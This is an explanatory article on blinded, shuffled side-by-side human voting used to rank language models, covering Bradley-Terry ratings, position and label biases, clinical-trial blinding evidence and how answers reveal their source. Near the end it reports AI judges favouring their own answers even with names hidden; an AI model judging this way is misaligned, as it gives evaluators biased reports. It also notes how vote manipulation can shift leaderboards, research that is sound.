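# Blinded, shuffled side-by-side voting on language model answers, and its known biases

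## What a side-by-side vote is

In a side-by-side vote, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, written by different language models, and picks the better one. Some designs show more than two. Developers and researchers collect thousands of these votes, mostly to rank models on open-ended requests that have no answer key. Usually the voter does not know which model wrote which answer (blinding), and software displays the answers in random order (shuffling).

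The votes come from public arenas and closed panels. A public arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt and vote between anonymous models. A closed panel is a group of recruited voters, called annotators, who follow written instructions to judge a prepared set of comparisons.

### One comparison from start to finish

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* The prompt asks for a sentence made from the words kitchen, sit and table. One model writes "A man sits at a table in a kitchen." The other writes "The kitchen sits at the table." Software randomly labels one answer A and the other B. The annotator reads both and chooses A, B or a tie. Almost anyone will prefer the sentence about the man. The software then looks up which model wrote the chosen answer and records a 1 for that model and a 0 for the other.

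A companion example, using the words jump, pool and swimsuit, is harder to judge. One answer has a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and the other warns against jumping into a pool without a swimsuit. Both sentences are sensible, so a tie is likely. In the actual experiments, up to ten annotators worked from shared guidelines, and their agreement averaged about 70%. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about two models, and evaluators need many votes.

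Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public platform that runs the same procedure on visitors' prompts. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, receives two anonymous answers, and can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The visitor can vote for either model, "tie" or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. A keyword filter also removes conversations that mention a model or its maker. Visitors can keep chatting after they see the names, but the analysis uses only votes from the anonymous stage, according to the platform's launch post.

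Voters often make more than one choice per pair. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, annotators answered six questions about each pair, choosing Version A, Version B or Tie for each question.

### Where the method came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave paired comparison a mathematical basis in 1927, to measure things that have no physical unit, such as attitudes. In this method, people choose which of two items has more of some quality, and their choices over many pairs are used to place all the items on one scale. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out a related calculation for chess tournaments in which some players never met. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1952.

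Chatbot researchers later adopted the method, with crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) as the voters. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested several designs in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. In one, the worker chatted with a bot and, after each message, chose between two replies, one from each of two models, shown in random order. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. In another, the worker read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length.

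Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023. Its new feature was that unpaid members of the public voted on answers to their own prompts. Arena reported 4,700 valid anonymous votes after about a week, and by January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. The platform was still adding new models to its rankings in October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

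### Why ask for a comparison

Scores given to one answer at a time, say from 1 to 7, are hard to compare because people use the scale differently. One voter's 5 may be another's 7, and a voter's own 5 can drift over an afternoon. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that scoring requires evaluators to hold a consistent standard across everything they judge, while a comparison requires it only for the pair on the screen. Similarly, Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they saw little hope of getting a large crowd to apply one grading rubric.

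People can make fewer mistakes when they compare two items than when they score each one, even though scores should contain everything a comparison does and more. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numeric answers, while others saw the same questions in pairs and said only which answer was larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, people who compared got the order wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for people who gave numbers. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. So people do not seem to compare by scoring each item in their heads and then subtracting.

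How far this carries over to language model answers is less clear. The task in that set which most resembles judging prose was rating advertising taglines, and it showed the smallest gap, 29% against 31%. (Taglines have no correct order, so there the figures count disagreement between participants.)

Closer evidence comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same machine translations in different formats. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, agreement was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. Picking the better of two barely improved it, to 0.238 and 0.240, although the researchers estimate that this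 cost about a third less. Agreement was highest, at 0.251 and 0.359, when translators saw both versions and marked the errors in each.

The advantage of comparison over scoring looks larger for pictures. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same experts scored and compared the same Chinese paintings. Agreement on the ranking was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. For chatbots, Smith and colleagues found that neither method was clearly better. Scoring one model at a time did well when the models were similar in kind and differed only slightly in quality, such as two models of different sizes. For text, the case for comparison therefore rests about as much on speed and cost as on accuracy.

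### What a comparison loses

A vote for A means only that the voter preferred it to B, and both answers may be wrong. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, notes that "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'." Goldberger and Rudi (2026) make the same point mathematically in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. Raising or lowering the quality of every item by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so comparisons contain no information about the average level. A model can therefore win most of its votes whether the models being compared are all excellent or all useless.

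A "both are bad" button helps only if the analyst keeps the extra information. Boubdir and colleagues counted both "both good" and "both bad" as ties. In *Add "both bad" option*, the forum user ChuckMcSneed asked the company Atla to add the button to its own voting site. Atla replied that A, B and tie already cover every outcome, and that one more option would lead to others, such as "both good" and "both mediocre". Atla is right about ranking, but those three options don't show whether the top model is good enough to use.

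A vote also doesn't show how large the gap is, since a narrow preference and an overwhelming one are recorded the same way. The format can change which answer people prefer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores and comparisons from people for the same pairs of answers and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 cases. That figure includes cases where people scored two answers equally but preferred one, and the inconsistent pairs tended to be ones that people saw as close. But some of the disagreement was substantive. In some cases, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score, then preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two side by side.

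A tie may depend more on the prompt than on whether the two models are equally strong. Ties make up roughly 30 to 40% of votes in the three arena datasets that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Rating systems normally treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. When the researchers skipped those updates, the ratings predicted later votes about 1 to 3% better in relative terms, even though those votes still included ties. Ties were about 37% more likely on the prompts that the language model GPT-4.1 graded as easiest, while the gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect.

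### From votes to strengths

The simplest summary of many votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which voters choose a given model's answer. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30. Its win rate is 50% if ties count as losses, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the analyst drops ties.

A win rate also depends on the opposition, since 60% against weak models may be less impressive than 45% against strong ones. Nor can evaluators easily have every model meet every other: 50 models make 1,225 possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model handles both problems by giving each model a single number, its strength. Write sᵢ for the strength of model i and sⱼ for that of model j. Then

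P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in strength into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%.

The formula also works in reverse, converting a win rate into a gap between two models. At a win rate of 60%, the odds of winning are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so the models differ by about 0.41 in log-odds. On the chess-style scale that arenas tend to publish, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the same gap is about 70 points. These gaps can be added together. If model i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time, then i leads k by about 0.81 in log-odds, which predicts a win rate of about 69%, even if no voter has compared i and k directly.

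Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Not every pair of language models has to be compared, as long as a chain of comparisons connects each one to every other. Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two ratings after each vote, so the results depend on the order of the votes. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it is better suited to statistical estimation.

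The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction. The strengths are therefore relative, and analysts have to fix one language model's strength at an arbitrary value such as zero. The basic formula also has no term for the position in which an answer appeared, though analysts can add one. "Strength" here means a tendency to win votes, which may or may not reflect quality.

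### Random error and bias

Any win rate from a limited number of votes includes random error, which shrinks as the number of votes grows. With 100 independent votes, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 votes, the margin is about 1 point.

Critics pointed out that the same model had received Arena scores of 1069 and 1054, and Arena had to explain the difference. The scores had margins of error of 18 to 27 points, so their ranges overlapped substantially, and a 15-point gap predicts a win rate of only 52%. Arena now prints, beside each model's rank, the best and worst rank that the margins allow.

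Collecting more votes does not remove bias. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, defines bias as systematic error, meaning that many repetitions of a study would still reach the wrong answer on average. Suppose two models are equally good, one is always shown on the left, and one voter in ten picks the left answer regardless of what it contains. The left-hand model gets those 10% of votes plus half of the other 90%, for a win rate of 55%. After 100 votes, the margin of error still includes the true value of 50%. After 10,000, it runs from about 54% to 56% and excludes the true value, so the extra votes have only made a wrong result look certain.

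Three biases come up again and again in side-by-side voting:

- Familiarity bias is a tendency to favour or disfavour an answer because the voter knows, or thinks they know, its source or style, and blinding is the precaution against it.
- Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its slot, and evaluators counter it with shuffling or with counterbalancing, which assigns slots so that each model appears equally often in each one.
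- Fatigue is a decline in the care or consistency of votes as a voter makes more of them, and the usual precautions are breaks and a cap on the length of a session, one continuous sitting.

Recent studies routinely use the first two precautions. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) replaced names with A and B, randomised the left-right order separately for each case, and discarded all judgements from annotators who significantly favoured one side. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, shuffles the models by default.

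Fatigue is less clearly a bias. If tired voters guess, they favour neither model, but they move every win rate towards 50%. If one vote in five is a coin flip, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 58%, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this. If tired voters default to one slot instead, fatigue adds to position bias. Fatigue can also hurt one model in particular if that model's comparisons are concentrated at the end of a session. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a study that used blind scores rather than votes, guarded against this by limiting participants to 60 judgements per session and balancing the order so that any remaining fatigue affected all the models equally.

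## What knowing the author does to a vote

In a single-blind vote, only the voter doesn't know which model wrote which answer. In a double-blind vote, the person running the session doesn't know either, which matters whenever the two of them talk. Suppose an engineer from the company behind one of the models answers the annotators' questions during a session. If the engineer knows which answer came from that model, a remark such as "have another look at the second paragraph" can move a vote, even if the engineer means to be fair.

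Public arenas are close to double-blind because software picks the models and displays the answers, and no experimenter is present to influence the voter. But the people who analyse the votes can usually see the models' names, and they decide which votes to throw out.

Blinding has been an established principle in clinical trials since around 1950, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, call the term "double-blind" ambiguous. A trial can blind the patients, the staff who treat them, or the assessors who record their outcomes, and readers can't tell from the term which groups were unaware. A vote described only as "blind" is ambiguous in the same way.

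In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) count people as blinded only if they stay unaware of the treatment assigned throughout the trial. If a voting site calls the same model "Model A" in every comparison, a voter who learns its real name is unblinded for the rest of the session.

### How a name can change a vote

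Knowing which model wrote an answer most obviously affects a vote through the model's reputation. A voter who has heard that a model is the best available may give it the benefit of the doubt when two answers are close. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among voters, uses Chatbot Arena's votes partly because hidden names prevent voters from judging a model by its reputation. If names were shown, a ranking could also reinforce itself, because a model at the top of the leaderboard would gain a reputation that won it votes and kept it there.

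A model's reputation creates expectations that affect how voters read its answers. A voter who expects a weak answer may hunt for mistakes, while one who expects a strong answer may read a vague sentence charitably. Voters may do either without realizing it.

A loyal voter wants a particular model to do well. Habit can also affect a vote, because a person who uses one model every day gets used to its tone and layout, and another model's answers may then look odd or unhelpful. Both loyalty and habit were visible in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a working routine and others who had grown attached to the persona of GPT-4o or o3 and felt bereft.

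An anonymous developer responded with a website where people could compare GPT-5 and GPT-4o blind, over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but a substantial share chose GPT-4o. People decided for themselves whether to take the test and whether to post the outcome, so the split is weak evidence about users in general. The site also had no version that showed the names, so it could not measure how the names affected votes. Hiding the names prevents loyalty to a name from affecting the vote, but people may still pick GPT-4o's answers because they like the way it writes, and some may recognise the model by its style.

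It is debatable whether a voter who uses the model's name is making a mistake. If a model is known for inventing references, a reader who can't check them has a good reason to trust it less, and blind voting removes that reason. This is a loss for someone choosing which chatbot to use, but an advantage for someone measuring the models, because each vote is supposed to be new evidence about the answers. If voters rely on what they have already heard about a model, each vote counts that earlier evidence again.

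### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers test the effect of an author's name by changing the label on identical texts. In an early example from 1991, the psychologist Raymond Gibbs and colleagues showed readers the same metaphors, attributed either to a famous poet or to a computer program. Readers found the metaphors more meaningful when they were attributed to the poet.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, applied the idea to side-by-side choices in a 2025 experiment. They used *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one dull anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a short instruction. The 556 participants saw pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better matched the intended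 style. Each person judged five pairs, with the left-right order randomised.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the blind condition, the passages were labeled only A and B, and nothing in the task mentioned AI. In the second, each passage carried its correct label, either Queneau and his translator or GPT-4. In the third, the researchers swapped these labels, so GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. Each participant saw only one condition, so nobody could notice that the labels changed.

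Blind participants chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 47.8%, and with reversed labels it rose to 61.5%. The passages were the same throughout, so the labels caused the gap of 13.7 percentage points between correct and reversed labeling. Participants took about 116 seconds to decide when blind and about 90 seconds with a label, which fits the idea that people use a label as a shortcut.

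Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had earlier found larger effects with more ordinary writing. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did three tasks, choosing the more readable of two paragraphs, the better summary of a news article, and the more persuasive of two arguments. In each pair, a person had written one text and ChatGPT, Claude or Llama the other. The labels were "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". Each task had 600 pairs in each of three conditions (blind, correct labels and reversed labels), and three workers judged each pair, for a total of 16,200 judgements.

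The table shows how often participants in the two studies chose the AI text.

| Texts compared | Blind | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Rephrased paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive arguments (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

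In the crowdworker study, reversing the labels moved the result by 32 to 37 points, more than twice as much as in the literary study. The two studies differ in texts, participants and labels, so it is hard to tell why the effects differ. Before giving a preference, workers in the blind condition had to guess which text a human had written. They did little better than chance on two of the tasks and got 57% right on the summaries. But the question made them think about authorship even though the labels were hidden.

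The literary study has a different weakness. One of its labels named a celebrated author and the other named software, so participants may have been responding to Queneau's fame as well as to his being human. The researchers repeated the test with plainer labels, but only on AI judges. For human voters, the 13.7 points therefore combine a preference for human authors with whatever Queneau's reputation added.

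Labels may matter less when voters can check an answer against a clear rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. Reversing the labels did not make it more popular. Under its own label, 12 of 31 people chose it, and 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as Queneau's. These samples are too small to give more than a hint. But summaries can also be checked against the article, and crowdworkers showed the largest label effect of all on those.

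### How large the effect is in ratings

The Bradley-Terry model can include labels. Give each label a bonus, b, which may be negative, and add it to the strength of the text that carries it:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (bᵢ − bⱼ)]))

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference between the labels, bᵢ − bⱼ, but doesn't change the difference between the texts, sᵢ − sⱼ. Averaging the log-odds from the correct and reversed conditions therefore gives sᵢ − sⱼ. Subtracting the reversed log-odds from the correct log-odds and halving the result gives bᵢ − bⱼ.

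In the literary experiment, the log-odds of choosing the AI text were about −0.09 with correct labels and 0.47 with reversed ones. If a label adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds, the blind value should be their average, 0.19, which means the AI text would win 54.7% of blind votes. It won 55.3%, so this assumption works well here. For the crowdworkers' choices, the same calculation comes within two percentage points of the blind result for paragraphs and arguments, and within about four for summaries.

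Half the gap in the literary experiment is 0.28 in log-odds, or about 48 points on the chess-style scale that arenas use for ratings. The crowdworker study gives 116 to 141 points. Effects of that size could reorder many models on a leaderboard, where neighbours are often a few points apart.

The formula also shows why an analyst who has only named votes can't correct them for the bonus afterwards. When each model always appears under its own name, the analyst can estimate only the sum of its strength and its bonus. Collecting more named votes doesn't help, because many combinations of the two fit the data equally well. Separating them requires some blind votes or some votes with swapped labels.

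### When a label does nothing, or helps

An "AI" label doesn't always lower a text's ratings. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, asked 1,383 people in the United States to rate a story written by ChatGPT, telling some that the writer was ChatGPT and others that it was "an author". The label made no meaningful difference to ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. In a second experiment, 1,342 people rated poems by ChatGPT, and naming ChatGPT as the writer lowered all three ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. This small effect came mostly from poems written in the first person. The researchers suggest that readers object when a machine appears to describe a human experience.

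These participants each rated a single text, so they never saw a human label next to an AI label. A side-by-side vote shows both labels together, which may be one reason the label effects in the table are larger. But knowing the source can affect preferences even without that contrast. In a field experiment reported in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), participants saw questions that each came with one answer, written by a person or by an AI. Overall they preferred the AI's answers, but that preference was significantly smaller among the half who knew the source.

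*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's involvement in adverts even improved people's responses, both in a field experiment on social media and in a survey experiment. The adverts were written by people, by ChatGPT, or by the two together. The researchers showed them with and without the authorship, to separate the effect of the label from the quality of the writing. An analyst therefore can't correct for a label by assuming that it always lowers an AI text's score by a few points.

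The evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI makes people less sensitive to labels. In the poetry experiment, people who knew AI tools well marked down first-person poems somewhat less, although this was only marginally significant for two of the ratings. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect people's judgements of faulty arguments, and found that participants were still swayed by the labels even though they used AI a good deal. About 82% correctly recalled the label they had seen. The rest had missed or misread it, so an average over all participants may understate a label's effect on people who notice it.

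### Would the names of rival models do the same?

All these experiments compare a human label with an AI label, or an AI label with none. Voters on a model leaderboard would see two AI labels, such as "Claude" and "Gemini", if names were shown. No published experiment appears to have shown human voters the real or swapped names of rival language models and measured how their votes changed. Similar tests on AI judges have had conflicting results. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that false names shifted the judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges favoured their own model's answers slightly less when the names were visible.

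The human experiments show that a few words about the source can change which of two about equally good texts people choose, but not how big the change would be between two models. A general dislike of AI writing would lower both models' bonuses by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the ranking.

The remaining factor is the difference in reputation and loyalty between the two names. It could be tiny for two obscure models and large for a famous model and an unknown one. Queneau's name in the literary study is probably the closest thing to a brand in this evidence, but nobody has separated its effect on people from that of the word "human". A single measurement would also soon be out of date, since a company's reputation can change with its next release.

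If voters' loyalties are divided, showing the models' names could change many individual votes but barely move the overall result. Suppose voters who can't see the names would choose model A 60% of the time. Suppose also that half of them are fans of A, so that seeing the names adds 1 to their log-odds of choosing it, and the other half are fans of B, for whom it subtracts 1. With the names shown, the two groups would choose A about 80% and 36% of the time, for an average of 58%. On a platform where one company's fans are in the majority, these errors would no longer roughly cancel out.

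Researchers could run the missing experiment simply by using a fixed set of answer pairs and randomly assigning voters to see no names, true names or swapped names, as in the literary study. Votes that visitors cast on Arena after the names appear can't replace this experiment, because those visitors have already read the answers blind and chosen to continue.

### What clinical trials found

Clinical trials are a closer parallel in one respect. An assessor often judges some patients who received a new treatment and others who received an older one or a placebo. If the assessor knows who got which, hopes for the new treatment can affect the judgement, much as excitement about a new model might affect a vote.

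The best evidence comes from trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome in the same patients. As in a label experiment, only the assessor's knowledge differs. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), a review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, pooled such trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had improved. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the treatment by 36% on average, measured in odds ratios. An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. With later trials added, the average is 29%. The follow-up on outcomes measured on a scale, such as symptom severity, found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68%.

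A few misjudgements can produce a bias of this size. In the 2012 review, the typical trial had only about 3% of its patients in the wrong category. If a treatment does nothing, and 15 of 100 treated patients and 15 of 100 untreated patients fail to recover, the odds ratio is 1. An assessor who hopes for good news might count three doubtful treated patients as recovered and three doubtful untreated patients as not recovered. The failures then become 12 and 18, and the odds ratio falls to 0.62. Misjudging six of the 200 patients, or 3%, is enough to make the treatment look effective.

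Assessors can therefore agree often even when there is a bias. The same is true of votes, although close contests are less sensitive than this example. If seeing the models' names flips 3% of all votes from B to A, A's win rate rises from 50% to 53%, a gain of about 21 points on the arena scale. A blind voter and one who sees the names would still agree on nearly every comparison where one answer was clearly better.

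In 2020, Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear effect of blinding in MetaBLIND, a much larger study of 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared blinded trials with unblinded ones and calculated a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio below 1 would mean that unblinded trials reported larger benefits. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, they estimated the ratio at 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). They found no clear sign of more bias when outcomes were more subjective.

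The two findings are easier to reconcile because they come from different kinds of comparison. The earlier reviews compared two judgements of the same patients. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, and differences in their patients, doctors and methods could hide or imitate the effect of blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports the same contrast. Four comparisons between trials gave a pooled ratio of 1.01, while comparisons within trials found exaggerated effects for subjective outcomes. A 2024 study of side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, also compared separate trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors.

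Misclassification is a more plausible explanation for the missing effect than confounding alone. Researchers who blind their assessors may also be more careful in other ways, but that should make unblinded trials look more biased than they are. The main MetaBLIND analysis counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded. Some of those trials had probably used blinded assessors, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

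The results also overlap, even though their main estimates differ. MetaBLIND's interval includes an average exaggeration of up to 14%, and the 2012 review's interval, from 0.43 to 0.96, includes one as small as 4%. The trials may differ too. Few researchers pay for two sets of assessors, and those who do may be studying outcomes they already suspect are prone to bias. If so, unblinded assessors could cause serious bias in some trials and very little in the average one.

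The same-patient comparisons deserve more weight on the narrower question of whether knowing the treatment changes a person's judgement. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) reviewed both kinds of evidence and reached a similar view, rating the within-trial evidence for yes-or-no outcomes as moderate certainty and the between-trial evidence as low certainty. MetaBLIND is more informative about how much unblinded assessment distorts ordinary published trials, and its results suggest that the average distortion may be small.

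An annotator who applies written criteria to someone else's prompt has a job similar to an assessor's. A visitor to a public arena, who asks a question and then reports which answer was more satisfying, is more like a patient describing their own symptoms. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) cites an average exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations when patients who report their own outcomes know their treatment. MetaBLIND's estimate for such patients, a ratio of 0.91 with an interval from 0.61 to 1.34, was too imprecise to confirm or contradict this.

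Despite their null result, Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding until other researchers have repeated the study. Blinding can be expensive or impossible in medicine, since a patient in psychotherapy knows they are receiving it, but hiding a model's name from a voter costs almost nothing.

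## When voters recognise a model without its name

A voter who can't see a model's name still reads its answer, and the answer may be enough to identify the model.

"Familiarity" can mean that a voter recognises a particular model, likes a style out of habit, or learns during a session that one slot always holds the same model. Hiding the name does not prevent any of these, and each needs its own precaution.

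### How an answer reveals its source

Voters can most easily recognise a model when its answer names the company that made it. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers asked anonymous models on Chatbot Arena to identify themselves, and traced 64 privately tested models to ten providers. They couldn't identify another 14. Arena's keyword filter removes conversations that reveal a model's identity this way, so the main effect is wasted votes, but the filter can't catch subtler clues.

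Refusals can help voters identify a model, because companies train their models to decline different requests and to word refusals differently. A regular user may also guess which model is which if one answer appears in two seconds and the other takes twenty, unless the site holds both back until the slower one is ready.

Wording and layout are harder to hide. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that, among models from 2024, ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" and put key points in bold, while Claude preferred "based on the text" and plain lists. The clues were different by late 2026, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). GPT models tended to use curly quotation marks and drop the comma before "and" in a list, Claude models put spaces around dashes, and Gemini models used strings of adjectives.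 A voter who learned to spot a model last year may therefore misidentify it now.

### How well software tells models apart

Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of answers it had not seen, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then removed information from the answers, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy again.

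| What remained of the answer | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| The meaning, paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| The formatting, with all text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Many features of an answer can help identify the model, so removing one leaves others. Even the choice of content can help. *StoryScope* (2026) tested a classifier on stories by people and by five AI models. Using only narrative choices, such as whether gossip drives the plot, the classifier scored 68.4% on a measure of accuracy for which chance is 16.7%. Adding stylistic features raised the score to 77.3%.

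Desai and colleagues showed language models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without training a classifier or giving a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 20% of texts from eight other companies. The detectors were much worse at naming the exact model. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, named it correctly for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. These texts were not chat answers, but Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with chat prompts. Their classifier was right only 59.8% of the time when choosing between four sizes of the same Qwen model.

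Style therefore seems to reveal a model's company more readily than its version, so two versions from one company should usually be easier to blind than two rival products. But the developer of the blind test between GPT-5 and GPT-4o still told both models to write short answers without formatting because it was otherwise "too easy to see which one is which", VentureBeat reported.

### How well people do it

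Voters may not notice the information that a classifier finds in an answer. Most experiments with people test only whether they can tell AI writing from human writing, and the results vary widely. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish AI news articles from human ones. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts, clinicians identified 40% of Claude's abstracts and 57% of GPT's as AI-written. But in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly classified 83% of answers as human or AI.

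The type of text may explain part of this. News articles and abstracts follow strict conventions, whereas a specialist's reply to a patient can look unlike a chatbot's. Experience also seems to matter. In a 2025 experiment by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used language models for writing judged whether 300 articles were written by a person or a model, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. Visitors to a public arena are probably closer in experience to those five than to the general public.

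Telling one model from another is a different task, and there is much less evidence about it. But a voter who uses one chatbot all day needs to recognise only that one to vote for it out of loyalty.

The effect of recognition on a model's win rate depends on how many voters recognise the model and how much this changes their votes. Suppose that showing everyone the names would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 53%. If a fifth of voters recognise the model without its name, and they react like everyone else, its win rate rises by only 0.6 points. But they may react differently, because the people best able to recognise a model are often its heaviest users and may be its fans.

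Voters may also recognise a model and still vote no differently. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people judged answers by therapists and by language models. They guessed the source well above chance, but how well they could tell the two apart did not predict their ratings.

Recognising a model also makes deliberate manipulation possible. Anyone who wants to push a model up a public leaderboard has to know which answer came from it, so anonymity protects against manipulation as well as bias. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) warns that this protection is incomplete, since software can trace answers to their models. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal ran simulations with Arena's public data and found that a model could move by as many as five places if 10% of votes were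 careless or dishonest. Platforms respond with bot detection, limits on votes and searches for unusual voting patterns.

### Liking a style without recognising it

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some of them once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave higher ratings to the items they had seen more often. He called this the mere exposure effect.

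People's preference for things they have seen before doesn't depend on recognising them. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc flashed irregular shapes at people for a thousandth of a second each, then showed each shape next to a new one. People picked out the shape they had already seen 48% of the time, no better than chance. But when asked which shape they liked more, they chose the old one 60% of the time.

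Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments found a modest average link between repeated exposure and liking, a correlation of 0.26. A 2017 review by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. Most of this research used simple images, sounds or words, so it's uncertain how strongly the effect applies to a page of advice from a chatbot.

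If it does apply, a daily user of ChatGPT may prefer a similar answer in a blind vote without thinking of ChatGPT. This isn't clearly an error, since a company choosing a chatbot for its staff may want them to feel comfortable with its style. But on a public leaderboard, this preference would favour whichever model most voters already use, and the advantage might fade once they got used to another.

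Evaluators could ask voters which chatbots they use and compare the blind votes of each chatbot's users. A difference wouldn't prove that using a chatbot made people prefer its answers, since they may have chosen it because they already liked its style. A better test would be to assign people to use different chatbots for a few weeks before they vote.

AI judges offer a rough parallel. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. When the names were hidden, models placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher, on average, than the other judges did. The gap was 1.15 positions when the researchers showed the names for the same 200 questions. Hiding the names therefore didn't remove the preference, and the researchers suspect that the judges respond to features such as style and formatting.

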